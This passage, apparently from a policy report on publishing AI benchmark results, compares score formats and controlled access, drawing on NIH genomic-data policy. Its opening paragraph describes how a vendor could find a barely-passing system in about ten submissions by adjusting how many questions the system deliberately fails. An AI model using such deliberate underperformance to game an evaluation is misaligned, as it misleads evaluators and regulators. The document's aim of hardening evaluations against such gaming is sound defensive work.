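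The format matters much more when a vendor can submit repeatedly. Even a pass-or-fail result can confirm a candidate if it depends on the exact score, as a regulator's announced delays can. A vendor needs about ten submissions to find a version of its system that barely passes, if it adjusts how many questions the system deliberately fails and halves the range each time. Checking each candidate then takes one more submission (own calculation).

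The table compares the options for our test, assuming that systems give repeatable answers (own calculation).

| What the evaluator publishes | What readers learn | What a vendor can gain | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | The gap between two systems, with a typical error of 3.9 points | Confirms a candidate with two submissions | Whether the score is possible on a test of that length |
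| Score rounded to a whole point | Almost the same | Confirms a candidate with a few more submissions | Less, because every whole percentage is possible on 200 items |
| Noisy score, 30 scores at μ = 1 | The gap, with a typical error of 5.5 points | An advantage of at most 38% on any item | The stated amount of noise, but only a reviewer can check the draw |
| Band chosen from the noisy score | A rough level of ability | No more than from the noisy score | Whether the evaluator fixed the bands in advance |
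| Pass or fail, from the exact score | Which side of the pass mark a system is on | Confirms a candidate after about ten submissions | Whether the evaluator fixed the pass mark in advance |
| Exact scores under controlled access | Only what approved users report | Nothing, unless it gets approval or a user leaks the scores | Approved reviewers can check the scores, and the items if they get those too |

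If the evaluator tests 30 systems once and lets nobody submit a second version, it can publish exact scores on a long test of ordinary questions. If vendors can return with new versions, it should publish noisy scores and count each one towards a fixed limit. On a short test of hazardous material, the noise may be so large that only a broad score band is worth publishing, and the evaluator should share the exact scores with a few approved people.

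Controlled access is better suited to item-level results than to an ordinary table of scores. Few people need item-level results, but reviewers need them to find faulty questions. An evaluator could borrow from NIH's *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data*, which describes a central committee that approves access for a year at a time and publishes each applicant's reason for wanting the data. The public would then at least know who had seen the results and why.

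Any restriction should also have a review date. NIH meant its 2008 closure to be temporary, according to NHGRI, but took ten years to reverse it.
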